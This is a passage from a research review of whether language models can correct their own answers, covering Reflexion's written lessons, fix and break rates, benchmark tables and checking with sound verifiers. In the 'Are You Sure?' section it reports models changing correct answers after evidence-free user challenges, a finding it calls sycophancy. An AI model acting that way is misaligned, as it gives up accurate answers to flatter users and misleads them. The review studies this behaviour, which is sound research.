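The lesson step also let GPT-4 analyse the failure before writing new code, so it may help a reasoning model less.

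### Lessons that repeat the same mistake

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of Reflexion running on GPT-3.5-turbo in ALFWorld. The agent needed at least one lesson in 50 of the 134 tasks. In 16 of those, at least half of the later lessons were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 lessons from these 16 tasks mentioned the task's object. For example, one task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator restated the task before every attempt.

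To find out whether the lessons caused the failures, the researchers reran the 16 tasks and erased the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first try that had taken it seven and eight trials with its lessons. It didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts, which suggests that they were too hard for the model with or without faulty lessons. The paper states in one place that the agent solved none of the 16 tasks in the original runs, but it also lists between 2 and 14 trials to solve each one. If those counts are right, the agent did better overall with its faulty lessons than with no memory.

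Dixit and colleagues then used a small program to do part of the diagnosis instead of the model. It searched the record for repeated actions and for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens", and put them in the reflection prompt along with the task description. After this change, 86% of the lessons named the right object, though restating the task probably accounts for some of that. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than before. The additional task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, where the agent's old lessons had repeated a search route from a different room. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, named the right object every time without this help but solved only two tasks, so an accurate lesson was often not enough.

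The researchers argue that lessons go wrong when the agent is told only that it failed. In WebShop, 121 of 218 repeated lessons described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without saying which requirement the item didn't meet. A failed unit test, by contrast, shows an input and the expected result. Memories filled with near-identical lessons were less common on HumanEval (4 of 23 problems) than in ALFWorld (16 of 50), but with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

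### Written lessons in newer agents

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies self-reinforcing error as the main risk of storing written lessons, since one wrong lesson could influence thousands of decisions if the agent keeps it for several weeks.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, tested Reflexion with the small model Qwen3-8B on five tool-use benchmarks. Reflexion raised the average score from 40.2 to 44.7 and improved results on four of the five. The score rose from 26.2 to 34.5 on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, but fell from 11.4 to 6.8 on VitaBench, which has the longest tasks.

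Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to the critique coming from the same model that failed. If a tool returns a result that looks normal but is wrong, nothing in the prompt contradicts the failed plan, so the critique tends to repeat it. This is plausible, but the length of the tasks may not be the cause. About three quarters of the decline came from one category, in-store services, where the score dropped from 24.8 to 11.0. On tasks that combine several services, the base model's score was already close to zero and fell only from 1.2 to 1.0. Dong and colleagues also don't say how the agent was informed that an attempt had failed, which made a large difference in the original experiments.

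Even exact feedback may not help much if the agent keeps refining a wrong idea. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) had DeepSeek V3.2, with its extended reasoning turned off, write programs for puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. Running a program on the examples showed exactly where its output was wrong, but preventing the model from using this feedback to revise lowered the success rate by only 0.75 points, or three of 400 puzzles. Letting the model instead start a new search for the rule after a failure raised the rate from 57.5% to 67.25%, at about two and a half times the cost. *CoMem* (2026) draws new ideas from a separate memory trained on the agent's successes and failures on other tasks.

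Many agents now store know-how as "skills", folders of instructions that may also contain scripts and examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human-curated skills with skills that agents wrote for themselves, using 87 tasks with fixed pass-or-fail tests. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The researchers tested self-written skills on three of these combinations.

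| Agent software and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

This is only an indirect test of Reflexion, because the agents wrote their skills before attempting the task and had no failure to learn from. Li and colleagues also found that some agents never opened the skills they had written and that writing them took effort away from the task. Some of the skills that agents did use were confidently wrong. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, warns that without outside evidence a self-written library can't exceed the ability of the model that writes it.

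*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports better results, with pass rates of 75.5% to 85.2% for three agents using skills they had created. Each rate covers only the tasks for which that agent had a skill (44 to 47 per agent), so the rates may partly reflect easier tasks. Claude Code did slightly worse with its own skills than with human ones, but its own were cheaper to use.

A lesson can be right about the failure that prompted it and still hurt performance on other tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested lessons on tasks where they should apply, on tasks that only looked similar, and on tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped on the first kind and hurt on the second. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, and errors built up as the agent added more lessons. Narrowing the conditions under which a lesson applied often kept the benefit and reduced the harm. Human-curated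 skills also lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, typically because they prescribed one heavy procedure without specifying when to use it.

Reflexion does not check whether its lessons are true. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, describes this as a general weakness of systems that learn from their own reflections. It cites a proposal to have separate models write and judge the lessons, and to store only those they agree on. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes the simpler safeguard of requiring evidence for each lesson. To record that a service is unreliable, an agent would have to cite, say, three occasions when the service failed.

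Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, instead judge each lesson by what happens when the agent uses it. Their agent learned from 2013–2016 data to forecast the share prices of five large technology companies, and was tested on 2017 data. After each batch of about 16 forecasts, a second model compared the agent's reasoning with and without the stored rules against what the market had done. The system deactivated rules that repeatedly made forecasts worse, but kept them and their records in case conditions changed back. The same accumulated experience made forecasts considerably better than having no rules when the system had this check, but worse when it didn't. Five related shares over one year are a narrow test, and the training data of models built long after 2017 may include how those shares performed.

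## Revising without outside feedback: controlled tests

Reflexion's lessons helped most when tests, a simulator or an answer key showed which attempts had failed. In intrinsic self-correction, a model has no such signal and must decide for itself whether to change its answer. A round of revision can fix some wrong answers and make some right ones wrong, so the score may barely change even when many answers do.

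### Counting fixes and breaks

Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the break rate and f the fix rate. After one round, the right answers are those that survived revision plus the wrong ones that revision fixed:

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)f − ab. Revision therefore helps only if

f > b · a / (1 − a)

If a model starts at 50% accuracy, revision helps when the fix rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) exceeds the break rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). At 90% accuracy, the fix rate has to exceed nine times the break rate, because there are nine right answers for every wrong one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If revision breaks 2% of those, the model loses 18 right answers, so it has to fix more than 18 of the 100 wrong ones to improve its accuracy.

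Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that high accuracy also limits the share of right answers that revision can break without lowering accuracy overall. At 95% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so if revision breaks more than one right answer in 19, accuracy falls even if every wrong answer is fixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this limit matters especially for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

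The same formula gives the accuracy at which revision breaks even, f/(b + f). This produces the 36% threshold for the models Samanta and colleagues tested.

In one of Reitich's experiments, the small open model Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs, all of which already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. If a model with that break rate started at 90% accuracy, it would have to fix more than 70% of its failed programs for revision to raise its accuracy. Llama 3.2 had solved only 37% of the tasks at first, so fixing 5% of its failed programs would be enough. When the prompt also included material written by another model, Llama 3.2 broke 100 of the 357 programs, so extra context can make revision break more working programs.

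### The 2023 experiments on reasoning

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and the other models on 200 questions per set, or 100 for HotpotQA. The last column gives the results when they used oracle labels to decide when to stop.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With oracle labels |
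|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade-school word problems | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5, grade-school word problems | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

The oracle label sets the break rate to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. On multiple-choice questions, it also narrows the choices by ruling out each wrong answer. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that guessed at random among the options not yet rejected would fix, on average, half of the wrong answers in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning, close to the 89.7% it reached with the oracle label.

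Huang and colleagues published the totals but not how many wrong answers were corrected or how many right answers were made wrong. Reitich shows how far the totals constrain these numbers. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 word problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it corrected between zero and nine and made between eight and 17 right answers wrong. With oracle labels, it must have corrected exactly four.

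By the same reasoning, GPT-4 had changed between 13 and 22 of its right answers to wrong ones after two rounds. Even a split of 22 new errors and nine corrections would occur only about 3% of the time if the two were equally likely, so the decline was probably real. The newer GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 90.0%, a net loss of three questions, which could easily be chance.

Some of the damage came from a prompt that implied there was a mistake. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When the next prompt told it to "find problems with your answer", its reply claimed there was a mistake and gave a wrong answer instead. The same prompt helped with another problem, where the model had subtracted the same absent guests twice when counting party bags.

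More neutral prompts lowered scores less. When the prompt only asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, it scored 91.0% on the word problems after each round, one fewer correct answer than at first. But with the same prompt, the score of Llama-2-70B, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% in two rounds. None of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried raised either model's score above its initial score.

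They also repeated an earlier debate experiment, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answered a word problem, read one another's answers and answered again.

| Responses per problem | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate between models improved on the 76.7% accuracy of a single answer but was less effective than a simple vote over the same number of responses. A second round of debate did not improve accuracy, whereas adding three more responses to the vote raised it by 2.9 percentage points. Huang and colleagues argue that debate is a kind of vote in which the models decide the outcome, rather than a program that counts answers.

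### Rules for a fair test

These experiments suggest three rules for testing self-correction. The system must not use oracle labels, even to decide when to stop. The test should compare it with a method that uses the same amount of computation, such as self-consistency with an equal number of samples. And the first prompt should be as informative as the revision prompt, since Self-Refine's large gain in constrained generation disappeared once the first prompt contained the full instructions.

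Kamoi and colleagues explain in their survey that a study's requirements depend on its claim. To show that a model can improve its own answers, a study needs a good first prompt and no oracle labels. To show that revision is better than other methods, it can start from weak first answers, but it has to compare the final answers with those of strong alternatives that use a similar amount of compute.

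The survey, which covers work up to May 2024, found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. Some studies used oracle labels to decide when to stop revising. Others tried to make replies less harmful but asked for harmlessness only in the revision prompt, so the first reply was easy to improve.

Kamoi and colleagues also identified exceptions. One is a task with many separate answers, such as naming politicians born in New York. Chain-of-Verification has the model check each name with a separate question, which is easier than judging the whole list. Another exception is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24 and can check a solution with simple arithmetic.

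Kamoi and colleagues also set a standard for negative results, requiring studies that report failed self-correction to use strong prompts. They observe that most work on intrinsic self-correction, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple ones. Tests of a few prompts on 2023 models therefore cannot establish a claim as broad as the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

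### Challenges that contain no evidence

Users often ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" without knowing whether its answer is right. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such challenges in *Are You Sure?*, using 67,640 conversations with ten models on seven classification tasks. A simulated user raised the same challenge whether the model's answer was right or wrong, so the challenge contained no evidence about the answer. The test still isn't strictly intrinsic self-correction, because the user speaks between the model's two answers.

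The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. The drop depended on the wording of the challenge: accuracy fell 8.1 points after "Are you sure?", 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?", and 22.8 after a claim that a teacher had called the answer wrong. The models were apparently yielding to the user's stated opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. Laban and colleagues contrast this with research on human test-takers, who typically gain from changing their answers after reflection.

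All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but 88.4% of its first answers were right. In 1,000 answers at these rates, it would change about 92 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so nearly three quarters of the answers it changed would have been right. Even if it corrected every wrong answer it changed, its accuracy would fall by at least 5.7 points. The measured loss, averaged over tasks and challenges, was 6.4 points.

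The flip rates are outdated, since all ten models date from 2023, and Laban and colleagues found that extra training could reduce the effect in one of them. But when any mostly accurate model is challenged without new information, it can still change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, even if each wrong answer is more likely to change.

### Tasks where revision helps

Stav and colleagues reported much better results in June 2026. They tested models from four families (Mistral, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini) on satisfiability puzzles, word games and two hard question sets, Humanity's Last Exam and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH). A typical satisfiability puzzle has 19 variables and 40 clauses. After the model proposed a solution, they prompted it again to check every clause and correct any errors. For BBEH, the model wrote a separate critique before revising its answer.

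On the 234 puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On 400 multiple-choice questions from BBEH, it fixed 12.75% of all items but broke 13.25%, so its score fell by 0.5 points. These shares understate the difference between the tasks because they don't account for how many answers were right or wrong to begin with. The table converts them to fix and break rates, in percent.

| Model | Puzzles: accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | BBEH multiple choice: accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate |
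|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 49.7 | 6.2 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 11.8 | 35.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 73.7 | 0 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 19.6 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68.0 | 0.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 11.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 57.6 | 0.7 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 26.7 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 → 100 | 100 | 0 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 25.0 | 3.5 |

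The puzzles are easy to check, which can explain both halves of the result. A model that checks a correct solution clause by clause finds no violation, so it has no reason to change the solution, and in these runs the models rarely broke a correct one. If the solution is wrong, the model finds a particular clause that fails and can start the repair there. No such procedure exists for a question about which film someone would enjoy, so a model that answers it again is mostly giving another opinion.

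To test this explanation, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 sub-tasks in BBEH for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the task requires. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from revision, at 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision raised scores on zebra puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house, by 16.2 points and lowered scores on movie recommendation by 4.3.

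The link is weak, however. Zebra puzzles received a verifiability score of only 36 out of 100. Dyck languages, a bracket-matching sub-task, had the highest score, 83, but gained just 3.1 points. For the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, verifiability had almost no correlation with the gain.

The prompts may explain part of the pattern. For the multiple-choice BBEH questions, the first prompt described the model as an "answering engine" and required a one-letter answer, while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Accuracy on a task that needs a lot of reasoning would then improve in the second pass even if the model learned nothing from rereading its first answer. Stav and colleagues say they made sure the revision prompts added no information about the task, but allowing the model to reason can matter as much as giving it more information.

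The puzzle prompts were more closely matched, since both included an instruction to analyse the formula, but only the second included one to go through the clauses one by one. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have achieved some of the gain in a single call.

For the puzzles, the revision prompts also called the model's answer a "proposed solution" and asked the model to act as a sceptical verifier. In two of the word games, they attributed the model's guess to another player. This framing may have helped, since Tsui found that models corrected planted errors far more often in a user's message than in their own replies, but Stav and colleagues did not test it separately.

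The study also had no comparison with repeated sampling, so it doesn't meet the equal-compute rule. If all the puzzles were equally hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 would solve an estimated 94% of them with two independent attempts and a short program to pick out any valid solution, about the same as it did by revising. In practice some puzzles are harder than others, so the figure would be lower. Revision may still be the better use of a second call, but the experiment can't show it.

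When initial accuracy is low, revision can look useful even if it is close to guessing. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after revision, which was not a significant change. Revision broke 17 of its 22 right answers and fixed 22 of its 178 wrong ones. A model with these rates can barely identify its right answers, and its accuracy rises because it has so few of them to lose.

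In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models replaced 38% to 85% of their clues and scored higher. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a very high revision rate as a warning that the prompt or task needs adjusting. A developer can monitor this rate without knowing the right answers.

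### Averages over methods and models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of several test sets, averaging the results over a range of models. On grade-school word problems, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.2% and Self-Refine raised it to 91.7%, but a single answer with chain-of-thought prompting reached 92.0%. On harder competition mathematics, Self-Refine did better than both kinds of single answer, reaching 81.8% compared with 75.1% for direct answers and 72.6% for chain of thought. Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six test sets where it was scored.

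The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised the score from 18.6% to 40.7%. These gains are hard to interpret because GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If the benchmark kept that format, the initial score was worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers extracted the answers. Revision could then have improved the score by fixing the format of the answers.

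The benchmark also found that extra correction methods gave reasoning models little benefit and took a lot of time. Its main example, DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to its first score on most tasks, but the smaller QwQ improved on most sets.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that stronger models fix a smaller share of their errors, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Three models answered 500 of the more complex grade-school word problems and then tried to correct their wrong answers.

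| Model | First accuracy | Errors fixed | Fix rate | Break rate at which revision stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29.1% | 12.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 26.8% | 13.6% |

Li attributes this to strong models making "deeper" errors. When the models classified their own mistakes, 62% of GPT-3.5's were in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Arithmetic slips are easier to correct than misreadings of the problem. Li's explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek's fix rate rests on 30 errors, and its confidence interval of 6% to 35% overlaps both other models' intervals. Nobody checked the models' classifications against human ones.

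The paradox does not hold in general, because in the puzzles that Stav and colleagues used, stronger models tended to correct a larger share of their errors. Mistral, the weakest model, had the lowest fix rate, and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest, corrected all seven of its errors.

Li tested only wrong answers, so the study has no break rates and can't show whether revision would have raised any model's overall score. The last column in the table, calculated from the formula, gives the highest break rate each model could have without losing accuracy. DeepSeek would lose accuracy if it broke more than five of its 470 right answers, while GPT-3.5 could break up to 45 of 332. Even if the three fix rates were identical, revision would be much riskier for DeepSeek because of its higher initial accuracy.

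### What happens over repeated rounds

According to Reitich, Liu and Meng (2026) use the fix and break rates in a two-state Markov model of repeated revision. In such a model, an answer is either right or wrong, and the chance that the next round changes its state depends only on its current state. If the rates stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

aₜ = a* + (1 − b − f)ᵗ (a₀ − a*), where a* = f / (b + f)

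As long as b and f aren't both 0 or both 1, accuracy approaches a* wherever it starts. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice BBEH questions, a* is 34.1%, and its first answers were already 35.0% correct. More rounds at the same rates would keep changing which answers were right but have little effect on accuracy. On the satisfiability puzzles, its break rate was zero, so a* is 100%, and a second round would raise accuracy from 93.6% to 98.3%.

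That last figure is probably too optimistic, because the errors that remain after one round tend to be the hard ones. In a separate test by Li, DeepSeek fixed 20% of its errors in the first round of repeated checking. At a constant rate, it would have fixed 49% after three rounds, but the total stayed at 20%. GPT-3.5 kept improving and reached 68%. The constant-rate model is therefore more useful as a diagnostic than as a forecast. If a* is below the current accuracy, another round at the same rates will lower accuracy, and a falling fix rate is a reason to stop even when the first round helped.

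### Why the studies disagree

The results of Huang and colleagues and Stav and colleagues are compatible, but the studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show why their results differ. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on word problems, so it had little room to improve, and the first prompt had already asked it to explain its reasoning. Most of the 2026 models started with far more errors, and the second prompt gave them either a procedure for checking or their first chance to reason at length.

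Comparisons within a study are more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of its 177 correct puzzle solutions but 53 of its 140 correct answers on BBEH, so one model's break rate can vary widely between tasks. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, since the model checked and revised its puzzle solutions in one step but its BBEH answers in two. On the same BBEH questions with the same prompts, break rates ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a difference that must come from the models.

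The wording of the critique prompt can affect accuracy after revision. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on the same 200 CommonSenseQA questions with two different prompts. Accuracy was 81.5% after one round with a prompt that said the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". A prompt that asked the model to determine whether the answer was correct and find the problems if it was wrong gave 74.5%, a difference of 14 questions.

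Fix and break rates also depend on the mix of problems. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, with one model answering again after reading another's solution. The estimates predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same and 7.1 points when all the new problems came from a single level.

A developer who wants to add a revision step therefore has to measure both rates with the intended model and prompts, on problems like those the system will be used for. Accurate models need larger tests because the fix rate can only be estimated from wrong answers. A model with 90% accuracy gets only about 20 answers wrong on a 200-question test, and GPT-4's 2023 test had nine wrong answers.

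## Checking answers with tests, constraint checkers and proofs

Outside experiments, nobody has an oracle label to stop revision when an answer is right. For some tasks, a program can show when to stop without knowing the answer in advance, by testing whether a plan obeys its constraints or whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Such a check is only as reliable as its rules, and gaps in those rules matter more as a model makes more attempts.

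### What the checkers do

| Checker | Takes in | Checks | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | The possible actions, the starting state, the goal and a plan | Whether each action is allowed when its turn comes, and whether the last state meets the goal | "Valid", or the action that fails and the condition it violates |
| Unit test | A program, an input and the expected result | Whether the program returns that result for that input | Pass or fail, usually with the actual result or an error message |
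| Proof assistant | A statement and a proof, both in a formal language | Whether every step follows from the axioms and definitions | Acceptance, or the step that fails |

Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time, shows how a validator works. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the blue block on the red one. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. If a model proposes to pick up the blue block and stack it on the red one, the validator rejects the plan at the first action because the red block is still on top of the blue one. If the model instead moves the red block to the table first, the validator updates the state after each action, finds every condition met and accepts the plan. It can accept any plan that works without needing a reference solution.

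A sound verifier never accepts an answer that violates the formal specification. Correctly programmed plan validators and proof assistants are sound. Unit tests are sound only for the narrow specification that the program returns the expected results for the tested inputs. The faulty odd-elements function meets that specification if the tests contain only the first two examples.

### A valid answer to the wrong specification

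A sound verifier can't detect a requirement that someone left out of the specification. If a delivery company's list of rules doesn't mention fuel, a validator will accept a plan in which every truck runs out of fuel. Similarly, a programmer who wants to prove that a sorting function works might write the theorem as "the output is in ascending order". A proof assistant will then accept a proof for a function that always returns an empty list, because the theorem doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

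Specifications made up of examples leave even more undetermined. In one of the grid puzzles that Moghe and Chin used, an arithmetic rule and a geometric rule both fit every example. All five programs from the simpler of their two systems used the arithmetic rule, which gave the wrong grid for the new input. The programs passed every example, so running them on the examples couldn't reveal the mistake.

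Formal proofs reduce how much a person has to check, but they don't eliminate human checking. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. If a result has been formalised, a mathematician can skip the steps of the argument but still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the proof doesn't rest on unproved assumptions. Some of the proofs in Khaitan and colleagues' test did rest on such assumptions. If a result hasn't been formalised, someone has to read the whole argument.

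### GPT-4 with its own verdicts and with a sound verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared self-critique with sound verification on 100 problems each of graph colouring, the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Graph colouring requires giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but disguises the names of the actions and properties, so an action might be called "succumb".

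The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the self-critique loop, it proposed a solution, judged and criticised it in response to a separate prompt, and then tried again, given all its earlier attempts and critiques, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program judged the answer and told GPT-4 only that it was wrong, or named the first error, or listed every error. For plain resampling, the researchers gave GPT-4 no feedback and no record of its earlier attempts. They repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer or the tries ran out. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

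| Method | Graph colouring | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 16 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 2 | 3 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 38 | 36 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 37 | 38 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | 34 | – | 83 | 6 |
| Resampling, 15 tries | 40 | 28 | 68 | 9 |
| Resampling, 25 tries | 44 | 42 | 72 | 14 |
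| Most common of 15 answers | 14 | 6 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique did so badly on graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected nearly all its correct answers. In 500 verdicts, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings (95.8%). The loop therefore discarded most correct answers and continued until it ran out of rounds, ending with a later, worse one. GPT-4 also accepted 25 of the 382 wrong colourings (6.5%), a higher rate than for correct ones (4.2%), so its approval did not help identify correct answers. Its verdicts were still 72.4% accurate overall because most of the colourings were wrong.

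The pattern was the same in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected 97.1% of the right plans. In ordinary Blocksworld, it accepted 18.6% of the wrong plans and rejected 15.5% of the right ones, and self-critique raised the score from 40% to 55%. (The paper gives an overall accuracy of 71.8% for these verdicts, but the counts behind the two error rates imply 82.4%.)

GPT-4's written critiques were unreliable too. On graph colouring, they referred to connections that didn't exist and often missed connections that broke the colouring rule. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 calculated the value of a correct expression as 24 in 81.6% of cases but called only 79.1% of these expressions correct, so it sometimes rejected an answer after calculating its value correctly.

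With a sound verifier, the graph colouring score rose to 38%, even though the only feedback to GPT-4 was that its answer was wrong. Resampling scored about the same, 40%, with much shorter prompts because they didn't include the earlier attempts. So the gain on this task came from many tries and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

### When the content of a critique matters

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the information in a critique has much less effect than earlier work claimed, and report "very little difference" between the three levels of feedback. This is true for three of the four problems, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 scored 60% when it was told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when it was told the first error.

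A 27-point difference on 100 problems is very unlikely to be chance. GPT-4 failed only 13 problems when told the first error, so at most 13 could have favoured the less detailed feedback, against 40 that favoured the fuller feedback. A split that lopsided would be very rare if each of these problems were equally likely to favour either kind. Telling GPT-4 the first error also did better than resampling without feedback 15 times (68%) or even 25 times (72%), so more tries alone don't explain the Blocksworld result.

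The kind of error may explain the difference between the problems. If a validator reports that the fourth action of a plan is impossible because a block is covered, the first three actions are known to work and the missing step is often obvious. In graph colouring, changing one point's colour to fix a conflict can create others. In the Game of 24, learning that an expression equals 12 gives little guidance on how to reach 24. GPT-4 gained nothing from the error messages in Mystery Blocksworld, even though they contain the same information as those in Blocksworld. This suggests that a model also has to understand the problem well enough to use the critique, though any difference would be hard to see with scores of 10% or less.

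*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which used a plan validator to select training examples for a planning model, reports a similarly mixed result. Validator feedback that located the error occasionally helped fix a nearly correct plan, but not reliably.

### Doing the validator's work in text

A newer study, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), found far larger gains from self-critique in Blocksworld. It tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and other 2024 models. On problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini's score from 49.8% to 85.5%, and taking a majority of five verdicts in each round raised it to 89.3%. With a real validator giving the verdicts, the score was 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5%, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, didn't improve on Blocksworld.

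The critique prompt told the model to go through the plan as a validator would. For each action, it had to look up the conditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. The researchers then removed parts of this prompt one after another in tests on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks.

| Critique prompt | First plan | After up to ten critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 55.7 | 79.5 |
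| Without the rules of Blocksworld | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1 | 57.5 |

With the shortest prompt, the gain fell from about 24 points to 1.4. The model also made 3.4 calls per problem instead of 6.1, which means it accepted its plans sooner. This supports Stav and colleagues' explanation for their satisfiability puzzles, that revision works when there is a definite checking procedure and the model follows it.

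The experiment shares some weaknesses with theirs. It has no comparison with the same number of fresh attempts. The model also seems to have written the first plan without step-by-step reasoning, since Bohnet and colleagues list chain of thought among the planning methods still to be tried. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving the model its first chance to work through the states.

Gemini's remaining errors were mostly false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. GPT-4 had the opposite problem on graph colouring. On the larger Blocksworld problems, a real validator still did much better, at 92.7% compared with 79.5%. Bohnet and colleagues argue that models must be able to work without a validator because most planning tasks don't have one. This is a fair point about tasks like arranging a holiday, but every problem they tested had a formal definition that a validator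 could use.

Nobody appears to have rerun Stechly and colleagues' full comparison on reasoning models. The closest evidence is from the satisfiability puzzles, where newer models rarely turned a correct solution into a wrong one. GPT-4's tendency to reject correct answers is therefore best treated as a finding about a 2023 model and its prompts. A sound verifier has an advantage either way, because even a model that checks carefully can make mistakes that the verifier can't.

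### Critiques based on tool results

Many tasks have no validator, but a tool can still supply some evidence for the model's critique. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model writes an answer, calls a tool, and writes a critique that includes the tool's output. If the model judges the answer correct, it stops. Otherwise, it writes a new answer with the old one and the critique in its prompt, then repeats the check.

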